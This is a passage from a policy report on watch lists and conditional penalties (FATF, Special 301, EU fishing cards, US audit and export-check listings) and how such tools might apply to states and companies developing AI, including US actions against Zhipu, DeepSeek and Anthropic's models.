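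Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested compliance in practice more directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they emailed thousands of firms worldwide that set up companies for clients and asked for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. International rules require these firms to identify their customers. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. The tax havens had been under international pressure for years, which is some evidence that pressure changes practice as well as law. The result also suggests that a list can miss serious offenders if the countries that draw it up are reluctant to examine themselves.

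### Special 301

Each year the US Trade Representative reviews how well other countries protect patents, copyrights and trademarks. Countries with problems go on the Watch List, and those with more serious problems go on the Priority Watch List. Neither list carries a penalty. Once a country has been on the Priority Watch List for a year, US law requires an action plan with benchmarks, and the president may act if the country fails to meet them. The worst offenders become Priority Foreign Countries, unless they are negotiating in good faith or making significant progress. The Trade Representative then has 30 days to decide whether to open an investigation that can end in tariffs.

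This is the closest match to a full tiered compliance regime, and Ukraine moved from the watch lists to tariffs. The United States designated Ukraine in 2001 for large-scale production of pirated CDs, withdrew some trade benefits, and put tariffs on $75 million of Ukrainian goods in January 2002. Ukraine tightened its law on disc production in 2005, and the United States lifted the tariffs within weeks. But it designated Ukraine again in 2013, partly because government agencies were using unlicensed software. In 2014 it found fault but imposed no penalty because of the political crisis in Ukraine.

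Ukraine was also an unusually easy target because it did not join the World Trade Organization (WTO) until 2008. WTO members have promised to take disputes covered by its agreements to the organization instead of imposing tariffs on their own. This makes the threat of tariffs, the last step of Special 301, less credible against most countries on the list. The United States will sometimes impose them anyway, as it did against China in 2018 without first designating it a Priority Foreign Country.

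Larger countries have held out for longer. The United States designated India in 1991 and later withdrew duty-free treatment from about $60 million of its exports, but India did not allow patents on medicines themselves until 2005, when a WTO deadline arrived. India appeared in every Special 301 report from 1989 to 2025. After 36 years, the listing is no longer much of a threat, and Indian officials have little reason to expect that one more concession would end it.

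The evidence on whether Special 301 works is weaker than the evidence on FATF. In *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, Bayard and Elliott (1994) examined 72 US trade disputes and judged that American negotiators got at least part of what they wanted in about half of them. Only some of these disputes concerned intellectual property, and all of them involved the threat of tariffs, so the study can't isolate the effect of being put on the Watch List.

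*Intellectual Property* (US Government Accountability Office, 2004) concluded that American efforts had helped strengthen laws abroad but that enforcement remained weak in many countries. Even the legal changes are hard to credit to Special 301 alone, because the WTO's agreement on intellectual property took effect in 1995 and obliged every member to raise its standards, whether or not it was on an American list.

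China shows the same gap between law and practice. It signed intellectual property agreements with the United States in 1992, 1995 and 1996 under the threat of tariffs, but piracy continued. *From Pirates to Partners* (2000), by the law professor Peter Yu, describes a cycle in which the United States made threats, China made promises and both sides soon returned to where they had started. Yu thought China would protect intellectual property once its own companies had some to protect. His argument is fairly hopeful when applied to AI, because a host state has its own reasons to prevent an accident.

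### Yellow and red cards for fishing

The EU's rules on illegal fishing, in force since 2010, require a certificate for most imported sea fish. The state where the boat is registered must confirm that the crew caught the fish legally. If the European Commission thinks a state is failing to police its boats, it issues a yellow card and proposes an action plan. The state has at least six months to respond, and trade continues during the talks. If the talks fail, the state gets a red card and the EU bans fish caught by that state's boats.

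The EU's own border officials can turn fish away, whereas FATF relies on banks to interpret its warnings. Sri Lanka received a red card in October 2014, when it was selling the EU about €74 million of fish a year. The ban began in January 2015, and the EU lifted it in June 2016 after Sri Lanka had improved its laws and its monitoring of boats. Belize was off the list within nine months. Cambodia's ban was still in force more than a decade after it began. A country that sells little fish to Europe loses little by staying on the list, and it can sell to other markets.

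Yellow cards alone have produced large reforms. Thailand, a major seafood exporter, received one in 2015. It rewrote its fisheries law, required larger boats to carry tracking equipment and set up inspections at its ports, and the Commission lifted the card in 2019. The Thai fishing industry then campaigned to loosen the new rules, and legislators backed the campaign. Ghana and Panama each had a yellow card lifted and later received another, much as Harrington's model would predict.

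*EU action to combat illegal fishing* (European Court of Auditors, 2022) found that the cards had led to useful reforms in most of the countries that received them. It was more critical of the EU's own members, whose checks and penalties varied widely, so fish that one port would reject might get in through another. The evidence on reforms is reasonably good, but nobody has a reliable count of illegal catches, so it is much less clear how many fish the cards have saved. A boat's owner can also register it in another country, which improves the listed state's record without reducing illegal fishing.

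The EU had not issued China a card by 2025, although China has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet and a long record of complaints against it. South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand had all received cards, so the Commission is willing to confront important trading partners, but perhaps not one as important as China.

### Listing the states that host AI developers

The fishing cards are the most useful precedent for a group of countries with a large shared market. A yellow card gives a government time to change its law while companies continue to sell, and the group can ban imports at its own border without anyone else's cooperation. But Europeans would struggle to replace American AI models, whereas they can fairly easily buy tuna from another country.

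Several AI proposals recommend a list like those used in finance, but far fewer companies would be in a position to enforce it. FATF relies on thousands of banks, so it doesn't matter much if a few ignore a listing. Only a handful of companies supply frontier developers with chips and cloud computing, and some of them own shares in those developers. One supplier's refusal could stop a training run, but the listing could be worthless if even one continued to supply the developer.

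An AI list might still give its readers more new information than FATF's does. Banks can buy detailed reports on their clients, but a hospital or an insurer has almost no independent way to check whether a developer reports its incidents. If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right that banks ignore the grey list because they have better information, a good AI list should influence buyers more than the grey list influences banks.

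It would also need to grade how a country applies its laws separately from the laws themselves, as FATF does. A host state could copy California's reporting rules word for word and never open an investigation. An evaluator could ask how many incident reports the regulator received, how many it checked and what it did about late ones, although a low number might mean either that developers had few incidents or that they didn't report them.

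Evaluators will not be able to tell from statistics whether an AI list works. FATF has listed more than 100 countries, and researchers still disagree about whether listing harms them. So few states host frontier developers that evaluators would have no adequate comparison group and would have to rely on individual cases.

FATF's new evaluation of the United States may soon show whether an international body can list its most powerful member. FATF adopted the evaluation in October 2026 and is due to publish it in December. Because the United States is a member, it would go straight to active review if its grades met any of the referral tests, but a public warning would still need a consensus of FATF's members, including the United States.

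## Case histories of lists of companies

American officials have twice listed Chinese companies to put pressure on the Chinese government, which would not let US inspectors in. The first case concerned audits, and China agreed to allow inspections 20 months after the threat became law. The second concerned exported technology, and China began to cooperate within weeks.

### The audit law

A company that sells shares on American exchanges needs an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions. China kept its inspectors out, partly by invoking state-secrets laws, as DLA Piper (2022) explains. In 2011 the PCAOB's chairman announced "accelerated efforts" to reach a deal with Beijing, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but 11 years later its inspectors were still waiting for access.

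Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. Under the act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) determines whether a foreign government is obstructing its inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then publishes the names of companies whose auditors the PCAOB can't inspect. These companies must disclose any government ownership and any Communist Party officials on their boards. If the SEC names a company three years in a row, it must ban trading in the company's shares on US markets. The company can end the ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect, but a second ban lasts at least five years.

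The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. In March 2022 the SEC named its first five companies, including Yum China, which runs KFC in China. Under a three-year count, the bans would have started in early 2024. But the Senate had voted in June 2021 to cut the count to two years, so Chinese officials had reason to fear bans in early 2023.

In April 2022 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) proposed dropping a rule that required Chinese regulators to lead any on-site inspection. The same month, it began helping the PCAOB get documents for investigations opened in March, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022).

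The two sides signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB had set three conditions: it would choose whom to inspect without consulting China, see complete audit papers and keep what it needed, and interview anyone involved in the audits. Its chair, Erica Williams, said there were "no loopholes and no exceptions", as quoted in Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’*. In its announcement, the CSRC put more stress on its own role, saying that documents would pass through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. This probably made the deal easier for Beijing to accept, and it hardly limited the inspectors as long as nothing was held back.

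### What the first inspections found

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, starting in September. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and deliberately chose from the kinds of audit that China had previously closed to them, such as audits of large state-owned companies. They added one audit after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork, which was a good test of the protocol because China could not have prepared for that choice.

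On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access and withdrew its findings from 2021. According to *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022), that restarted the count for around 200 companies at risk of removal. The cut from three years to two became law on 29 December, too late to have caused the access, although the prospect of it may have contributed. It makes the threat of removal stronger if China blocks access again.

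The PCAOB published the results in May 2023. In all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC audits, the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion. These figures are weak evidence about Chinese auditing in general, since inspectors pick audits that look risky, and the PCAOB had said that the problems resembled those in other first-time inspections. But the inspectors did have enough access to find these problems. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests.

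### The state companies that left

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five state-controlled companies announced that they would delist from the New York Stock Exchange: China Life, PetroChina, Sinopec, its subsidiary Sinopec Shanghai Petrochemical, and the aluminium producer Chalco. They cited the cost of keeping an American listing and the small share of their stock that traded there. Intelligize's *Chinese Companies Delist from U.S. Exchange as Audit Conflict Persists* connects the departures to the audit dispute.

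These companies gave up little by delisting voluntarily because investors could still buy their shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai. In the relocation model, they had a low R. Companies such as Alibaba had much more American money to lose.

The departures may also have made the protocol possible. The audit papers of an oil company or a state insurer are more likely to contain things that Beijing considers secret, so once these companies had decided to leave, the government risked less by opening the remaining papers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the inspectors still examined state-owned companies that autumn. The audit law also wasn't the only reason to leave, since two state-controlled airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, announced their delistings in January 2023, a month after the PCAOB lifted the threat.

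Inspectors may still review a company's audits after it leaves a stock exchange. The ride-hailing company Didi left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022, but its audit was among about a dozen that inspectors planned to review in 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

### Sixty days and another sixty

The second case concerns exported goods. Officials from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visit foreign buyers to confirm that they have the American goods they ordered and use them as declared. In China, the Ministry of Commerce has to arrange these visits, called end-use checks. Axelrod (2023) told Congress in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* that the ministry had not allowed any for over two years before October 2022.

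If BIS can't complete a check on a company, it can put the company on its Unverified List. This is a little harsher than a pure watch list, because exporters can no longer use licence exemptions when they sell to the company and must get a signed statement from it before selling it goods that need no licence. A company on the Entity List is much worse off, because exporters need a licence, which BIS can refuse, for the items named in the company's entry.

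On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) linked the Unverified List to the Entity List. Its rule, *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for putting a company on the Entity List, and stated that the cause may be outside the company's control. A memorandum by Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, set the deadlines. If a government does not allow a check within 60 days of a request, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List.

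The deadlines only start a decision, because a committee of several departments has to vote on any move to the Entity List. The committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously, whereas a single BIS official can take a company off the Unverified List. A company therefore has a strong reason to get its check done before the second deadline.

Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* criticizes BIS for not explaining how a company would learn whether it was on the list because of its government or because of something it had done itself, such as failing to produce the goods. A company that doesn't know the reason can't tell whether to change its own conduct or lobby its government.

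### How many firms came off and how many moved up

BIS added 31 Chinese companies and institutes to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. For companies already listed because of government obstruction, the policy's second time limit started immediately and expired on 6 December. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reports that Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, said that day that the Chinese ministry had been "more forthcoming". But he added that this was not the first such change of attitude and that the test was whether it lasted.

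| Date | Chinese parties added to the Unverified List | Removed after verification | Moved to the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 31 | 9 | |
| December 2022 | | 25 to 27 | At least 1 |
| August 2023 | | 27 | |
| December 2023 | 13 | | |

A blank cell means that no change is known. Sources disagree about how many Chinese parties BIS removed from the list in December 2022. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, quotes Estevez as saying 25, Li (2023) gives 26, and a law firm's alert, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, gives 27 without specifying that all were Chinese. In August 2023 BIS removed 33 parties, 27 of them in China. BIS therefore removed 52 to 54 Chinese parties in the policy's first year, not counting the nine it removed when it announced the policy.

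The chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies is the one clear case of a company moving up. BIS put it on the Unverified List in October and on the Entity List in December. BIS cited the risk that the company would pass goods to Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, so even this move was not simply a penalty for a missed check. No Chinese company seems to have moved up purely because its government missed the deadline.

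BIS completed more than 90 checks in China in the first seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023), and more than 130 in the first year. That was a record and cleared the backlog. The count doesn't measure how thorough the checks were. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry used to give inspectors as little as half a day.

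The claim that China had allowed no checks also needs qualifying. In October, BIS removed nine companies from the Unverified List that it had been able to verify, and Akin Gump notes that seven of them had joined the list only that February. BIS must therefore have verified these seven before the new deadlines existed, though perhaps without what Axelrod would count as a check. Some cooperation probably began when companies faced only the milder threat of the Unverified List.

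### Whether the threats still stand

The audit agreement has lasted four years. In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, became the first head of the board to visit mainland China and observed an inspection in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). He went partly because Washington is reviewing the deal. In February, SEC chair Paul Atkins had told senators that the board would examine whether it really has "robust access", Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) reports.

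This kind of review is healthy, because China could reduce access gradually without ever refusing an inspection. The PCAOB can reverse its finding without waiting for a yearly review. The agreement would be in greater danger if the United States banned Chinese shares for an unrelated reason. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to rule out such a ban. If Chinese companies could lose their listings even when inspectors have full access, Beijing would have much less reason to provide it.

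There is little public information about end-use checks after 2024. Axelrod was still praising China's cooperation in September 2024, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). The second 60-day deadline is a threat only if BIS is willing to use the Entity List. In June 2026 Reuters reported that Commerce had delayed adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce*. The delay came during a trade truce and may not have involved unchecked companies. Still, a Chinese official who read about it might reasonably conclude that missing a deadline had become less risky.

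### Why China opened up

In both cases, US officials asked for something specific, set a date and announced the penalty in advance. China could also comply quickly, because the ministry only had to schedule a visit and the CSRC only had to hand over existing papers. FATF asks much more of countries on its grey list, which may have to train police and win convictions before they can leave it.

Better relations are a poor explanation for the audit protocol. In early August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled military talks with the United States and suspended several other channels. It signed the protocol three weeks later. The BIS policy appeared on the same day as sweeping American restrictions on chip exports, which were unlikely to improve relations. Presidents Biden and Xi met that November, which may have helped keep the checks going, but the audit inspectors had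 already finished taking testimony.

Diplomacy probably had more influence on when BIS rewarded cooperation. BIS removed the 27 Chinese parties in August 2023, a week before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo flew to Beijing. China's foreign ministry credited "communication based on mutual respect", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List* (2023), but it was unlikely to admit giving in to a threat. On the US side, the PCAOB credits the audit law and Axelrod credits a policy he wrote, so the order of events is better evidence than either side's explanation.

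The pandemic is a more serious alternative explanation. The Star's report dates the improvement in end-use checks to the end of China's lockdowns, and travel restrictions could easily account for much of the two-year gap. However, BIS had completed enough checks to clear about 26 parties by mid-December 2022, when China had only just begun to relax its rules and still quarantined foreign visitors. The lockdowns may explain why the backlog was so large, but not why it started to shrink that autumn.

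Russia is a rough comparison. The same deadlines applied to Russian companies, and BIS moved every one of them on the Unverified List to the Entity List within about a year, according to *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (Kurland, 2024). The deadline and penalty were not enough to secure the Russian government's cooperation, because it had no wish to help American inspectors and the export restrictions it faced after invading Ukraine were already so broad that the Entity List added little.

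These cases are not a controlled test, and the two successes are not fully independent because they involve the same two governments in the same year. The threats very likely helped, since talks alone had failed for so long, but nobody knows how much access China would have granted without them.

### Applying the method to an AI developer's host

These cases offer country C a way to respond if country B forbids the developer to hand over its logs, as in the Larkfield example. C could announce that it will bar Larkfield's models if B has not released the logs within 120 days. Whether this works depends on how much B cares about Larkfield losing its market in C. China was protecting its own companies, including some of its largest, while Larkfield only rents or owns a data centre in B. If Larkfield lost its customers in C, most of the damage would fall on shareholders and staff in A, and B's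 government might barely notice. C would have more success if A were the state withholding the records, or if Larkfield could credibly threaten to move its training out of B.

The request would also have to be for access rather than safety. An inspector knows whether she has received the logs, just as a BIS officer knows whether he got into the warehouse. C could not check in the same way whether Larkfield's next model is safe, so B could never be sure it had met a safety condition. Even with full access, the harder work remains. In 2022 the PCAOB got everything it asked for and found seven of the eight audits it reviewed deficient.

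## US blacklists and export orders aimed at AI developers

In its last days in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into tiers and set how many American AI chips each could buy. Countries in the middle tier could get more chips by making security commitments. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later and has since dealt with countries and developers mostly one at a time.

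### Chips in exchange for commitments

The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, were in the top tier and could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could buy almost none. Most countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, were in the middle tier, and each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips in total from 2025 to 2027.

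There were two main ways to get more chips. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. A company based in the middle tier could apply for a special status that let it buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, if it met strict standards for protecting chips and models from theft.

Suppose country B is in the middle tier and a company there wants to build a data centre with 80,000 chips for Larkfield. This would exceed B's cap, but B's government could sign the agreement or the company could meet the security standards. Either would gain something valuable soon after making its commitments, whereas FATF can only offer to remove a country's bad label.

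The commitments mostly concerned smuggling and theft, so B could have earned its extra chips without passing any law on incident reports or dangerous training runs. The rule also assigned tiers largely according to a country's relations with the United States, so a country couldn't reach the top tier just by regulating AI well.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it. Commerce argued that the rule would burden American companies and had offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The diplomatic complaint was reasonable, since several of those countries were close allies. Because the rule ended before it had any practical effect, nobody knows how many governments would have accepted the offer.

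The US Commerce Department had promised to replace the old rule, but more than a year later it had neither published a replacement nor enforced the old rule, according to the Reuters report *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Deals in place of a rule

The administration instead negotiated separate deals. In November 2025, Commerce allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Like the diffusion rule, the deals offered access to chips in return for meeting such requirements, but there were no published terms that other countries could meet to get the same access.

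Commerce was also preparing an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies would sell packages of chips, models and security software to trusted foreign partners. According to Mondaq's *US Commerce Seeks Public Input On The American AI Exports Plan*, Commerce began by asking the public 28 questions, including what criteria should apply to "trusted partners".

China's position changed the most. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. That is more than 17 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-tier country over three years, although the chips were not all equally powerful. None had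 shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China.

The approved buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000. Both are now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. One department can therefore designate a company while another approves its purchases, which makes it hard for the company to tell how much the designation will harm it.

After the diffusion rule ended, Chinese developers could still rent restricted chips in data centres outside China without importing any. Commerce issued an interim rule to address this gap on 16 November 2026. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences before exporting advanced chips. The United States is therefore treating some countries differently again, this time because of the risk that chips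 will reach China. It has not publicly offered them more chips in return for better security.

### Zhipu after its listing

Two days after the Biden administration announced the diffusion rule, Commerce put Zhipu, a Beijing developer now also known as Z.ai, and its subsidiaries on the Entity List. Commerce said that Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernize China's military. Exporters needed a licence to sell Zhipu any goods, software or technology covered by American export controls, and Commerce would normally refuse it. As is usual for the Entity List, Commerce did not specify any step that would end the listing. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

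Zhipu quickly attracted funding. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into the company. It then raised about $560 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Zhipu also kept releasing models. It published the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025, and its chief executive said the model could run on eight of Nvidia's H20s, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. GLM-4.6 followed in September and could also run on chips from the Chinese company Cambricon. In January 2026 Zhipu and Huawei announced an image model trained entirely on Huawei's chips, and in February Zhipu released GLM-5, which it adapted to run on several Chinese chips.

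Zhipu still seems to be on the Entity List and does not seem to have publicly tried to satisfy the Commerce Department. A developer accused of helping the military could try to get off the list by giving up government customers and investors. Zhipu instead took more money from the state, though it might have done so even without the listing.

This is fairly good evidence that the listing did not stop Zhipu from raising money or developing models, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect. The US listed Zhipu days before DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released a model that made investors enthusiastic about Chinese AI. Export controls already kept the best American chips from every Chinese developer, so listing one of them added relatively little. Without the listing, Zhipu might have trained better models at lower cost.

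### DeepSeek's unpublished listing

DeepSeek has not been added to the Entity List, although a US interagency committee approved its addition in 2025. The committee also approved adding the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, The Straits Times reports. The Commerce Department then held back the listings. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for the list, has avoided adding Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing, according to people familiar with the matter.

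The case against DeepSeek was more detailed than the short public explanation for Zhipu's listing. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Neither claim has been tested in public, and because the US has withheld the listing, DeepSeek has no formal decision to contest.

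The delay makes the list much less useful. American suppliers have all heard of DeepSeek, but one of Reuters' sources pointed out that they may not know what the smaller companies do. Some of these smaller companies were due for listing because they had supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland. Until Commerce publishes the list, suppliers that want to avoid such customers can't use it to identify them.

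Commerce added no companies to its blacklist between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. It then added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting chips to China, and six related companies in South-East Asia, but not DeepSeek. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* mentioned that the 100 or so other listings had been held back but reported no plan to release them.

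The timing of the Megaspeed listing suggests that embarrassment mattered more than new evidence. American authorities had been investigating the company since 2024, and Gulf News reports that Nvidia put it on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, 17 months before Commerce acted. Then newspapers reported that Nvidia's chief executive had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked why Commerce had not listed the company, and Commerce listed it ten days later.

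Another addition was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips, and Alibaba will "seek all legal avenues" against the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A legal challenge could force Commerce to explain its evidence, though American courts usually defer to the government on national security.

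The scope of these listings is in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the entries lack the usual footnote that extends a ban to foreign-made goods containing American technology. The omission matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. Commerce replied that sending any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. Suppliers would be wise to assume that Commerce is right, but the listings should state their scope clearly.

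Being on the Entity List limits what DeepSeek can buy, but doesn't by itself stop Americans from using its models. The administration has used a separate power to restrict federal use. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. The Russian outlet The Insider's *Администрация Трампа собирается обязать компании США раскрывать использование китайских ИИ-моделей* adds that DeepSeek can no longer win government contracts. Private companies can still use its models.

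### A bill against model copying

American developers also accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers commonly distil their own models to make smaller versions, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google object when a competitor uses thousands of fake accounts to copy their models, which breaks their terms of use.

In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed H.R. 8283, a bill against the copying of American AI models. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report on a draft, calls it the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The draft would direct the government to identify companies in China and Russia that use improper techniques to copy American models. Officials would then consider whether to add those companies to the Entity List and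 whether to sanction them under the president's emergency economic powers, which come from a 1977 law and can include freezing a company's assets.

A company that received either sanction would normally appear on a public list and could apply for removal under existing procedures. If officials identified a company without sanctioning it and made its name public, the identification would work as a watch list, and cloud providers could decide whether to keep serving the company. If officials kept the name secret, only the government would know that it had taken the first step towards penalizing the company.

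Proving that a company has stopped copying would be harder than proving that it has admitted an inspector. The House select committee on China found that intermediaries spread requests across many accounts to hide who was making them. An American developer that saw suspicious requests stop might not know whether the company had given up or hidden them better. Most of the evidence would come from developers that compete with the accused company. The draft encourages a centre where developers and the government could share evidence. Sharing should improve detection but would not remove this conflict of interest.

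The bill's greatest weakness is that it asks officials to consider penalties they can already impose. Commerce approved DeepSeek's listing under existing law but did not publish it. Another finding against DeepSeek would change little if the same officials could withhold that too. A deadline for a public decision would do more, such as the 30 days Senator Pete Ricketts proposed giving Commerce to decide on Megaspeed.

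The House Foreign Affairs Committee planned to consider H.R. 8283, the model-copying bill, in April along with more than a dozen other export-control bills. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Lau and colleagues list four bills whose provisions lawmakers were trying to add to the yearly defence bill in November, and H.R. 8283 is not among them. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 8283 by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

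### Naming the customers

In November the administration considered a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Treasury and the White House science office discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. Officials wanted to discourage the use of Chinese AI without a ban that could anger Beijing or American companies.

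Airbnb would be covered because its customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The company says that most of its AI is American and that it runs the Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. A customer who sees only the words "Chinese AI" would not learn these useful facts.

The plan has the main feature of a watch list, since it relies on other people's reactions instead of a legal penalty, but it does not allege a fault. A Chinese developer that reported every incident and never copied a model would get the same treatment as one that did the opposite, so neither would have a reason to improve. Airbnb could end its own disclosure by switching models, but Alibaba could do nothing to end it.

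Disclosure may also have little effect on the developer's income. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen and run it without paying its maker. Chinese models are popular because they are inexpensive and good enough for many tasks. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but the ranking suggests that a label would have to put customers off considerably cheaper models.

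Enforcement would have been awkward for the government. Reuters found in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations.

### The order on Mythos and Fable

The administration's strongest action against any AI developer in 2026 was against an American one. In June, Commerce placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe this sequence of events:

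- **Early June.** President Trump signs an order that asks developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Taking part is voluntary.
- **Mid-June.** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly tells Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5, which is a way to get the model past its safeguards. Officials ask Anthropic to withdraw both models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refuses, and Commerce imposes the controls. Anthropic then removes public access to both models worldwide.
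- **26 June.** After two weeks of negotiation, Commerce allows about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June.** Commerce lifts the controls on both models.

The export controls also cut off users in the United States. An exporter normally needs a licence to send a controlled item abroad, but American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic said it could not block foreign users and its own foreign employees in real time, so it removed access for everyone.

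Few people expected this use of the law, but the idea that a model could be a controlled export was already familiar. The diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The June order instead applied to particular models that people were already using.

### What Anthropic had to do

The condition for lifting the order seems to have changed during the negotiations. White House officials first told WIRED that Anthropic had to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted this was possible. By the end of June, Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the original jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on shared standards for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department "reserves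 the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

Most likely, Anthropic fixed the specific fault and made some promises, and the government dropped its demand for a guarantee. If so, the order worked as a conditional penalty, since Anthropic had refused a request and then came to terms within about two weeks of losing its customers. But Commerce published no criteria in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether the new safeguard alone would have been enough or whether political pressure also persuaded Commerce to lift the order.

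A penalty can induce compliance even when its conditions are unclear, if it costs enough. Suppose a similar ban costs Larkfield $2 million a day and would last 50 days if Larkfield did nothing, so ending it immediately is worth $100 million. A $5 million repair is then worthwhile if Larkfield sees at least a 5% chance that it will satisfy the regulator.

Unpublished criteria are much less useful before the penalty starts. If Larkfield thinks there is a 2% chance of such a ban, avoiding it is worth $2 million, so it won't pay $5 million for the repair. Suppose the regulator publishes a rule that any developer with this fault will face the ban, and Larkfield thinks there is a 10% chance that inspectors will find the fault. Avoiding the ban is now worth $10 million, so Larkfield makes the repair. Other developers can do the same calculation without negotiating with the regulator first.

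Some evidence suggests that the order influenced another developer. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organizations vetted by the White House. It had not planned to restrict them, but the White House asked it to, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused. Developers will probably follow direct requests after an example like that. But the order gave OpenAI little guidance on how to make its next model acceptable, because developers haven't seen the standard they would have to meet.

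### The government's reasons and its critics

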